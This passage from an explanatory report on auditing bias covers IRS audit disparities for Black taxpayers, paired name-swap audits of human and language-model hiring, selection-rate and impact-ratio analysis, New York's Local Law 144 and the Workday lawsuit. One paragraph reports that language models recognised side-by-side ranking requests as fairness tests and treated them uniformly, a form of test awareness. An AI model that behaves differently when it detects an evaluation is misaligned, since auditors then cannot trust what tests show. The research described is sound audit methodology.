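Elzayn and colleagues applied both estimates to about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and the regression estimate was 1.71% and 0.36%. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it did not use race to select returns. The pattern was similar in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

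Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the income of low- and middle-earning workers and is worth most to those with children. Claimants of any race were audited more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown. Another 70% to 73% came from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants, though other reasonable ways of splitting the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. ABC News' *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and were the subject of 43% of the audits.

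Among claimants, the gap was between 1.95 and 2.89 percentage points, or about 20 to 29 extra audits for every 1,000 Black claimants. An audit by post takes a taxpayer around 30 hours, so the extra audits take roughly 590 to 870 hours. The IRS also usually freezes the refund until the audit ends, and many of these families are poor.

### How the target produced the gap

About three-quarters of the audited claims came through an automated program called the Dependent Database, whose stated purpose is to find people who claimed refundable credits they weren't entitled to. Because it focuses on credits, the program gives little weight to underpayment from hidden income.

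Black claimants were more likely to have claimed a child who didn't qualify (27% against 16% by the weighted estimate). This is probably partly because the rules often stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help to support, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Hidden income can also cost the Treasury far more than a wrongly claimed child, because each credit has a maximum.

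To test other targets, the researchers used the IRS's random research audits, which check nearly every line of a return. They ranked these returns in four ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the share of claimants the IRS actually audited.

| Claimants ranked by | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, others | Under-reported tax found per year | Examiner cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
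| Predicted total under-reporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Actual total under-reporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

The first row is close to the real audit rates of 3.00% and 1.04%, which suggests that it imitates the confidential IRS system fairly well. Moving to the second row reverses the gap and raises the under-reported tax found by $1.8 billion. The last two rows use knowledge that nobody has before an audit, but they separate the effect of the target from the effect of bad predictions. Even a perfect ranking by credit overclaims would leave a gap of about 1.1 points, so the target contributes to the gap by itself. The remaining 0.9 points or so of the real gap must have other causes, probably including worse predictions for Black claimants. For instance, birth records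 for the children they claim are more likely to lack the father's details.

Black claimants were audited more partly because they made more of the errors the IRS was looking for under the old target. But the study also found higher audit rates for Black claimants at every level of under-reporting, and IRS officials say that people with similar levels of non-compliance should face a similar risk of audit.

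Cost is the more serious objection. Returns with substantial business income cost $370 each to audit, compared with $23 for other claims, and they would rise from 3% to 93% of the audits. The average audit would cost about ten times as much. The extra $121 million would still be a bargain if the IRS had it, at about $15 of under-reported tax found for each dollar. On a fixed budget the case is weaker. The credit target finds roughly $180 per dollar of examiner time and the broader target $31, although the first audits on the new list would do better than that average. (All these sums are tax that audits identify, before appeals and unpaid bills.)

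### What the IRS has changed

The IRS (2023) wrote to Congress in September 2023 that its own work with the Treasury had confirmed the study's general findings. The IRS had also adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live, and expected the change to reduce the gap and find more tax per audit.

The biggest change was in the number of audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, records that the responsible division started 183,607 audits of the credit in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. This reduces the number of Black families who are audited, but halving every group's audit rate would not change the ratio between groups. Rates of 3% and 1%, for example, would become 1.5% and 0.5%, still three to one.

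The selection method has changed less. In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model within the existing Dependent Database. That August it began a pilot that selects claimants by their business expenses, which tests part of the study's alternative target. TIGTA found that the IRS had no numerical goal for reducing the racial gap, and in May 2025 the IRS still considered it too early to report how the new model had affected the gap. The IRS agreed to monitor audit demographics every year.

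The records used to judge success are also flawed, because the IRS counts an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer never replies, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024) by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. Planning from past results can therefore send more audits to people who don't answer letters rather than to people who owe tax, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. GAO also found that the IRS had not updated some risk scores since 2001.

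Conditions have since become less favourable to costly audits. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the IRS lost thousands of staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reported that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% to 26.5% over the same period. That increase gives the agency a reason to return to cheap credit audits. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, found that audits still fall mostly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

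### Where estimated membership fails

The probabilities are less accurate for some people than for others. Only people with distinctively Black first and last names who live in areas where almost everyone is Black get a probability near 100%. In North Carolina, a 50% cut-off would have misclassified 32% of Black taxpayers but only 9% of others. The first-name data come from mortgage applications and cover only the 4,250 most common names in them, and 27% of returns lacked at least one of the three clues. The method also counts Black people who are Hispanic or multiracial as non-Black.

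These faults did not change the main result. With five other sets of probabilities, the low estimate of the overall gap ranged from 0.70 to 1.02 points and the high estimate from 1.27 to 1.74. But estimates that bracket the true gap for the whole population can miss it for a subgroup. Among people who don't claim the credit, the national estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, while the true gap in North Carolina was 0.20, or 0.27 after reweighting the sample to resemble the country. The high estimate may also be too low for married couples who claim the credit and for people with high incomes.

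Gaps are even harder to estimate for small groups. If a language group makes up 0.5% of one district and 2% of another of equal size, and the districts' audit rates are 1.0% and 1.3%, the weighted estimate of the gap is 0.09 percentage points and the regression estimate is 20. Even if the covariance conditions hold, the range between these estimates is too wide to be useful. The regression estimate is so large because it divides by the variance of the probabilities, which is tiny when everyone's probability of belonging to the group is low.

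Some groups have no usable proxy. Surnames barely predict disability, for example, so everyone would get roughly the same probability of being disabled. The regression then can't measure a slope, and the weighted estimate is about zero however badly disabled people fare. An organisation could in good faith report that result as evidence of equal treatment.

### Whether to collect the data instead

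Asking people which group they belong to would solve much of this problem, but it creates a record that someone could misuse. An employer or lender that records race might discriminate more easily, and a government might use the data for something its citizens never agreed to. This is a current concern at the IRS. Williamson and Chen (2026) argue in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* that privacy protections for taxpayers have eroded.

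Leaving race out of its records did not stop the IRS from auditing Black taxpayers at several times the rate of others, and it made the gap hard to detect. It also doesn't fully protect privacy, since an analyst can still estimate the race of 148 million people without asking any of them.

Measuring a gap doesn't require a race field on every return, though. Suppose 10,000 Black claimants and 10,000 others, chosen at random within each group, reported their race for research only, and their audit rates were 3% and 1%. The sampling error on the 2-point gap would be about 0.4 points either way. That is slightly narrower than the range Elzayn and colleagues got from 28 million claimants' returns, although refusals to answer could bias the estimate. Such a survey could limit the exposure of personal data as the North Carolina match did. Treasury economists did the linking behind a firewall, left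 out political party and voting history, and gave the other researchers only anonymised results.

A separate sample of this kind seems better than recording race in every file or collecting no data, provided that the people who select cases can never see the sample. The argument is stronger for disability, which cannot be inferred from a name or address.

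## Run paired audits of hiring systems

In a paired audit, the auditor submits two invented applications that match except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compares the decisions. Because the applicants are invented, the auditor does not have to estimate which group they belong to. When the applications go to real employers, economists call this a correspondence study. The method has five steps.

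1. Sample real job postings.
2. Build applications that suit each posting.
3. Make the applications in each pair equal except for the name.
4. Submit them and record the decisions.
5. Count the pairs in which only one applicant succeeded, and see which group came out ahead.

Researchers who audit human employers send similar résumés, because an employer would notice identical ones. They assign the names at random, so the other differences between the résumés even out over many applications. Hiring software handles each request separately, so researchers can give it résumés that are identical except for the name. In both kinds of audit, if outcomes differ by name more than chance would explain, the names must be the cause. A difference in outcomes between real applicants could instead come from something in their applications that the employer saw and the researcher didn't.

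### How employers treated matched applications

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. They took distinctive names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not identify as Black. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black-sounding name on one résumé in each pair.

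Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Applicants with White-sounding names had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, while those with Black-sounding names had to answer about 15. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names. For Black-sounding names, the rate rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.61).

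In a much larger study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, usually eight to a job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% with distinctively Black names. That gap of 2.1 percentage points amounts to about 880 lost contacts across the 41,806 applications with Black names. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

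Employers contacted men and women at almost the same rate on average, but some companies favoured men and others women (the standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 points). So an average gap near zero can hide losses to men at some firms and to women at others. The gaps varied little with the outside software that ran the companies' application sites, so screening algorithms probably didn't cause the differences between firms.

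### Fourteen language models in the employer's place

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested language models in the role of employer. They used about 6,000 real entry-level postings, chosen to resemble the mix of firms in Kline and colleagues' study, and built four pairs of profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, with one Black-coded and the other White-coded. They submitted all 24,024 pairs to each of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026.

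The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The prompt included the firm, job title, location and posting date, but no job description.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-coded names by 2.12 points. This is about equal to the human gap of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their headline figure. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger than the human one, but they cite a human gap of 1.6 points.

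The gaps are equal only in percentage points, though. Employers contacted about 24% of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. With a gap of 2.12 points, the model rejected about 10% of the Black-coded profiles and 8% of the White-coded ones, so a Black-coded name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. Among the human employers, a Black name raised the risk of not being contacted by only about 3%.

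Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names over White-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. The gaps for two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

The gender results follow a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 male–female pairs on each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and two showed no significant gap.

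Gao and colleagues suggest that later training meant to align models with human values first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. They favoured White-coded names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black-coded names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed almost no gap in 2026. The wider panel fits less well, because only one model dates from 2023 and the newest, GLM-5.1, still favoured Black-coded names by 1.60 points. The audit also didn't compare models before and after alignment training, so it can't show what caused the change.

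The direction of the callback gap matters to applicants as much as its size. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, with White-coded profiles getting 30 fewer callbacks per 1,000 than otherwise identical Black-coded ones. An employer that replaced one model with another could unknowingly change which group gets fewer callbacks.

### Why the gap depends only on discordant pairs

A pair is discordant if one applicant gets a callback and the other doesn't. Among n pairs, let a be the number in which both succeed, b the number in which only the White-coded profile succeeds, and c the number in which only the Black-coded one does. The callback rates are (a + b)/n and (a + c)/n, so the gap is

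(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n.

Pairs in which both succeed cancel out, and pairs in which both fail add nothing to the numerator. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The other 22,628 pairs count only in the denominator.

McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the names made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses we would expect about 698 on each side. The test statistic is

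χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but each posting supplied four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

By the same arithmetic, if about 6% of pairs are discordant, as they were for GPT-3.5-turbo, an auditor needs roughly 4,700 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1 percentage point. Detecting a gap of half a point takes four times as many.

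| Model | Only White-coded name succeeds | Only Black-coded name succeeds | Gap in points (positive favours White-coded names) | McNemar's χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 185.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 46.8 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |

Gemma 4 31B has a significant racial gap and GPT-oss-120b does not, but GPT-oss-120b treated the two profiles in a pair differently five times as often. It called back only 13% of profiles in this test, and about 45% of those callbacks went to applicants whose otherwise identical counterparts it rejected. (The paper doesn't explain why the model called back 45% of profiles in the gender test.) Neither race did significantly worse on average, but many individual applicants got an arbitrary decision. An auditor would have to resubmit identical profiles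 to learn how many of these differences came from the names rather than random variation in the model's output.

Getting the same outcome for both applicants in a pair does not prove equal treatment either. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) points out that many employers may discriminate without showing it, because they would not have called back any of the fictitious applicants. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Of the rest, 111 produced more callbacks for White-sounding names, 46 produced more for Black-sounding names and 63 produced the same number for both.

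A yes-or-no audit can also miss a model's preferences if the model shortlists nearly everyone. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. Changing the applicant's name could have moved the score just as far without affecting the decision, so it is worth recording scores as well as decisions.

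An audit should also check that the system can assess qualifications. A system that gives everyone the same score passes any paired audit, but it is useless to employers and qualified applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several of those that appeared less biased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

### Why other audits reach different verdicts

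The results depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callback test. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked it and four other models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. When prompted to act as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more on average for the male versions. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the prompt described a regular recruiter or a senior expert. Racial gaps were less consistent.

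The male versions also had stereotypically male wording, such as "technical lead" where the female version had "people manager", so the test did not isolate the effect of names. When a follow-up varied the wording separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same split within a single study. The models it tested were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. An audit of those models would therefore show men bearing the cost if it measured callbacks, but women if it measured salaries.

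Realistic details can also reveal a gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used simple prompts with instructions not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added a company's name, location and culture statement, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the same instructions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. A stricter cut-off may leave more candidates close to it, where a slight preference can change the decision, but the experiments don't establish that this caused the gaps.

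The models' written reasoning gave no sign of these preferences. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal representations of race and gender, which kept every gap below 2.5%. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found that instructions to be fair did not remove a preference for women among five models judging Japanese résumés.

When a model ranks candidates, their order can matter more than their names. Roy and colleagues showed models a stronger and a weaker résumé side by side. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger one 58% more often when it came second than when it came first, where it was picked less than half the time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a smaller effect in the opposite direction: the first candidate in a list of four gained 0.11 places on average. An auditor who always listed the White-named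 applicant first could mistake either effect for racial bias, so each group needs to appear equally often in every position.

Side-by-side comparisons also make a test easy for models to spot. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave five recent models four copies of one application under four names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence of how they treat race in particular. When the researchers disguised the comparison by also varying the quality of the applications, the models called it a fairness test only 2% of the time.

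The disguised rankings, the ratings and the yes-or-no decisions all showed no significant racial gap. For callbacks, the 95% interval ran from −0.5 to +0.2 points, which rules out an average gap close to the largest ones in Gao and colleagues' panel. The two studies had only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B, and used different application materials, so the difference in results could come from the models or from the test. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base profiles for hiring, which is few for a general conclusion.

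Other employers use a language model to summarise applications for someone else to judge. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million résumé summaries with four models, changing only the names. The factual sentences hardly varied, but the sentence on how well the applicant suited the job varied slightly, mostly in a few extreme cases. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the names made decisions less stable without consistently helping or hurting any group. A comparison of group averages could miss this, as with GPT-oss-120b.

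These audits therefore conflict less than their headline findings suggest. An employer that uses the model to set pay or rank a shortlist can't rely on a result for callbacks. It has to repeat the audit with its own prompt and its own kind of decision.

### What matched applications leave out

Paired audits hold qualifications equal, so they cannot detect harm that comes from how a system measures qualifications. For instance, a paired audit would have missed the bias in the US health risk score, because the score did not use race and would have rated two patient files the same if they differed only in race.

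Economists separate the two kinds of harm as direct and systemic discrimination, a distinction that *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) credits to Bohren, Hull and Imas. Take two equally able people from groups W and B, whose records S_W and S_B differ because of their backgrounds. If A(group, record) is the decision, the total gap splits into two parts:

A(W, S_W) − A(B, S_B) = [A(W, S_W) − A(B, S_W)] + [A(B, S_W) − A(B, S_B)].

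The first bracket is direct discrimination, the gap that appears when only the applicant's group changes and the record stays the same, and this is the part a paired audit measures. The second bracket is systemic discrimination, the gap that comes from changing the record within the same group. Suppose an employer takes 2 points off for a Black-sounding name and gives 10 points for an internship that only the W applicant's family could afford. The audit would find a gap of 2 points, while the full gap between these equally able applicants is 12.

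The share of discrimination that a paired audit misses can be large in real data too. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimated that discrimination lowered the earnings of Black participants in one programme by a total of $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 came from direct discrimination. An audit of direct discrimination would miss the rest, about 40% of the loss.

Racial groups can pass a screen at different rates even when the model sees no names. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues removed names and contact details from about 10,000 real applications and had nine general-purpose language models score them. Depending on the model, the lowest-scoring racial group passed the cut-off at 64% to 81% of the rate of the highest-scoring group. A name-swap audit couldn't have detected these gaps, but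 they don't prove that the models undervalued anyone, because real candidates may differ in relevant experience. The researchers also work for Eightfold, which sells the hiring model that did best in their comparison.

Names are also an imperfect signal of race. *What's in a Name?* (2024) explains that this kind of audit identifies the effect of a name, which is not quite the effect of race. A name can also suggest social class, and many Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names. To check for a class effect, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names within the same race and sex. Class therefore probably doesn't explain much of the racial gap among employers. Language models could react to names differently, which an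 auditor can check by comparing results for each name.

A model that barely responds to names may still respond to other signs of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in requests for advice. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks found that membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college could produce bias even with the name removed. An audit can also use cues like these to test for bias against groups that names don't reveal. Kline and colleagues, for example, signalled age through graduation dates and found that applicants over 40 lost 0.6 points.

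Audits also usually measure callbacks rather than hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not convert their callback gap into a gap in hiring or pay because their applicants never attended an interview, where discrimination would add to the harm. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) adds that audits cannot reach jobs filled through personal contacts, and that they measure single decisions while discrimination accumulates over a lifetime. A gap of 2 points is a small loss on one application but may add up for someone who applies for hundreds of jobs.

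Finally, a deployed product does more than answer a yes-or-no prompt. Commercial screening software, such as the Workday tools now at issue in a California class action, may extract details from a résumé, rank the candidates and pass a shortlist to a recruiter. Each stage could create or remove a gap between groups. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking system typical of such products with 100 invented candidates. Changes to signals such as sex, age and disability moved the scores by acceptable amounts, but the candidates' ranks were less stable. The neutral version also produced a borderline result, so the group signals did not cause all of that instability.

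Employers and vendors can run this kind of test on their own systems. Outsiders can instead send matched applications through employers' websites, as Kline and colleagues did. That tests the software, its settings and the recruiter together, but can't show which of them caused a gap.

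## Compare selection rates in real hiring records

Records from employers and software vendors can show how many real people a hiring system turned away, which paired audits cannot do because they use invented applicants. An analyst calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who got through, and compares the rates. This requires no access to the software, but the result depends on which jobs the analyst counts together and on who is missing from the records.

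### The impact ratio and its significance test

Suppose a screening tool advances 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 21/30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal definition of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes it as "merely a rule of thumb", according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

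A low ratio can arise by chance, so it needs a significance test alongside it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual one. If s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups combined, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

If the tool treated both groups alike, z would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. With 100 men and 100 women, selection rates of 30% and 21% give z = 1.46, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With the same rates and 1,000 of each, z is 4.62, so the gap almost certainly isn't due to chance. At these rates, z reaches 1.96 with about 180 of each.

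The ratio does not measure how many people lose out. If a system selects 30% of men and 21% of women, 90 fewer women are selected per 1,000 who apply than would be at the men's rate. Rates of 3% and 2.1% give the same ratio, but the difference is only 9 women. A system can also pass the ratio test while discriminating. In Kline and colleagues' study of large employers, the ratio for applicants with Black names was 0.92, even though the names alone caused the gap. Small gaps also compound when hiring has several stages. A group with a ratio of 0.9 at each of three stages has an overall ratio of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

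### How pooling creates and hides gaps

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse and a bank use the same screening tool. Group A sends 200 applications to the warehouse and 800 to the bank, and group B does the reverse. The table shows how many applicants pass the screening if both employers treat the groups equally, and how many pass if both favour group A.

| | Warehouse | Bank | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
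| Equal treatment, group A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28% |
| Equal treatment, group B | 480 of 800 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 52% |
| Group A favoured, group A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28% |
| Group A favoured, group B | 264 of 800 (33%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 28% |

When both employers treat the groups equally, the pooled ratio for group A is 28/52 = 0.54, only because most of its members applied to the more selective employer. When both employers favour group A, group B's ratios are 0.55 at the warehouse and 0.40 at the bank, but the pooled ratio is 1.00.

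Bommasani and colleagues found hidden gaps of this kind in the records of pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

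The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, following US guidelines. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8. Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. After a correction for this, 10.6% of positions remained, and they had received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of the total. If those applications had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group's, another 11,513 would have gone through.

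An overall figure can also hide gaps within a single organisation. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public job agency whose staff search a commercial candidate database and shortlist people for employers. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. At the men's rate, about 29 more women per 1,000 would have been shortlisted for these jobs. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men.

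### Who is missing from the records

An analyst can't calculate an impact ratio for a group with no applicants, so it helps to compare the applicants with the local workforce first. Some people never see the advertisement. Galdón-Clavell cites research in which a platform showed adverts for science and technology careers to fewer women than men, although the advertiser had not targeted either sex. Others may never get into the database. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the agency's data contained none of them. They may not have registered, employers' requirements or staff searches may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the data. The database lets staff filter candidates by age and sex, and nobody records which filters they use or whom a search leaves out.

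A hiring tool can look fairer than it is when people it would have rejected give up on applying. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply one year, and the tool advances 30 men and 20 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.67. The next year is the same except that 25 of the women the tool would have rejected don't apply. The tool still advances 20 women, but that is now 26.7% of the 75 who applied, so the ratio rises to 0.89.

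Some applicants have good reason to stop applying. Among people who applied to four positions that used pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Part of the reason is that applicants could take the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, so different employers used the same results to assess them.

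Many other applicants are in the records without a group. About 60% of pymetrics applicants have no recorded race, and 24% of the Barcelona records lack gender. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate what these gaps could conceal. If a tool selected a_sel of a group's a_app known applicants, and x applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

a_sel / (a_app + x) and (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x).

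Suppose a tool selected 270 of 1,000 known women and 30% of men, a ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 39.2%. If the men's rate is held at 30%, the ratio could be as low as 0.75, and the tool might fail. The analyst can narrow this range if they know how many of the 200 the tool selected. If it selected 50, the women's rate is between 270/1,150 = 23.5% and 320/1,050 = 30.5%, and the ratio is between 0.78 and 1.02.

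### New York's mandatory audits

New York City has tried to make employers publish these figures. Under Local Law 144, employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers must tell candidates about the tool and post a summary of the audit, with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, auditors report the share of each group above the median score, which may not reflect who gets interviewed if the employer interviews only the top tenth.

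The law has large gaps. It does not cover age or disability. Auditors may pool data from several employers and omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers have published audits of their hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool's output outweighs every other criterion or overrides human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Some may also have chosen not to publish because a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost much more than the maximum penalty, which the study put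 at $547,500 a year.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits by November 2024, which came from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They report that 96% of the ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8, but that 53% of the audits in their own collection contained at least one ratio below that threshold. Both figures can be true because each audit reports many ratios. Missing data make even the good results doubtful. If all the applicants of unknown group could belong to whichever group was being checked, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resemble the rest, 28% could. A few audits were useless, including one based on scores from a random-number generator.

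The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These companies were already known to have posted audits, so reviewing them could not reveal employers that had posted none, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

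DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints. That refusal matters most because rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool was involved, so they have little reason to complain. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has since gained staff and funding and become more aggressive in general. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

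### The Workday lawsuit

Courts can order a company to hand over its records, but a case against Workday shows how hard it can be to get a selection rate this way. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its tools screen out applicants by race, age and disability. He said he had applied to 80 to 100 positions since 2018, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Because Workday was not the employer, he argues that it acted as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court allowed the case to continue in July 2024.

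In May 2025, the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined this group, called a collective. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that claims under California law could also proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. This could help applicants who live and applied for jobs in other states. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that she also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

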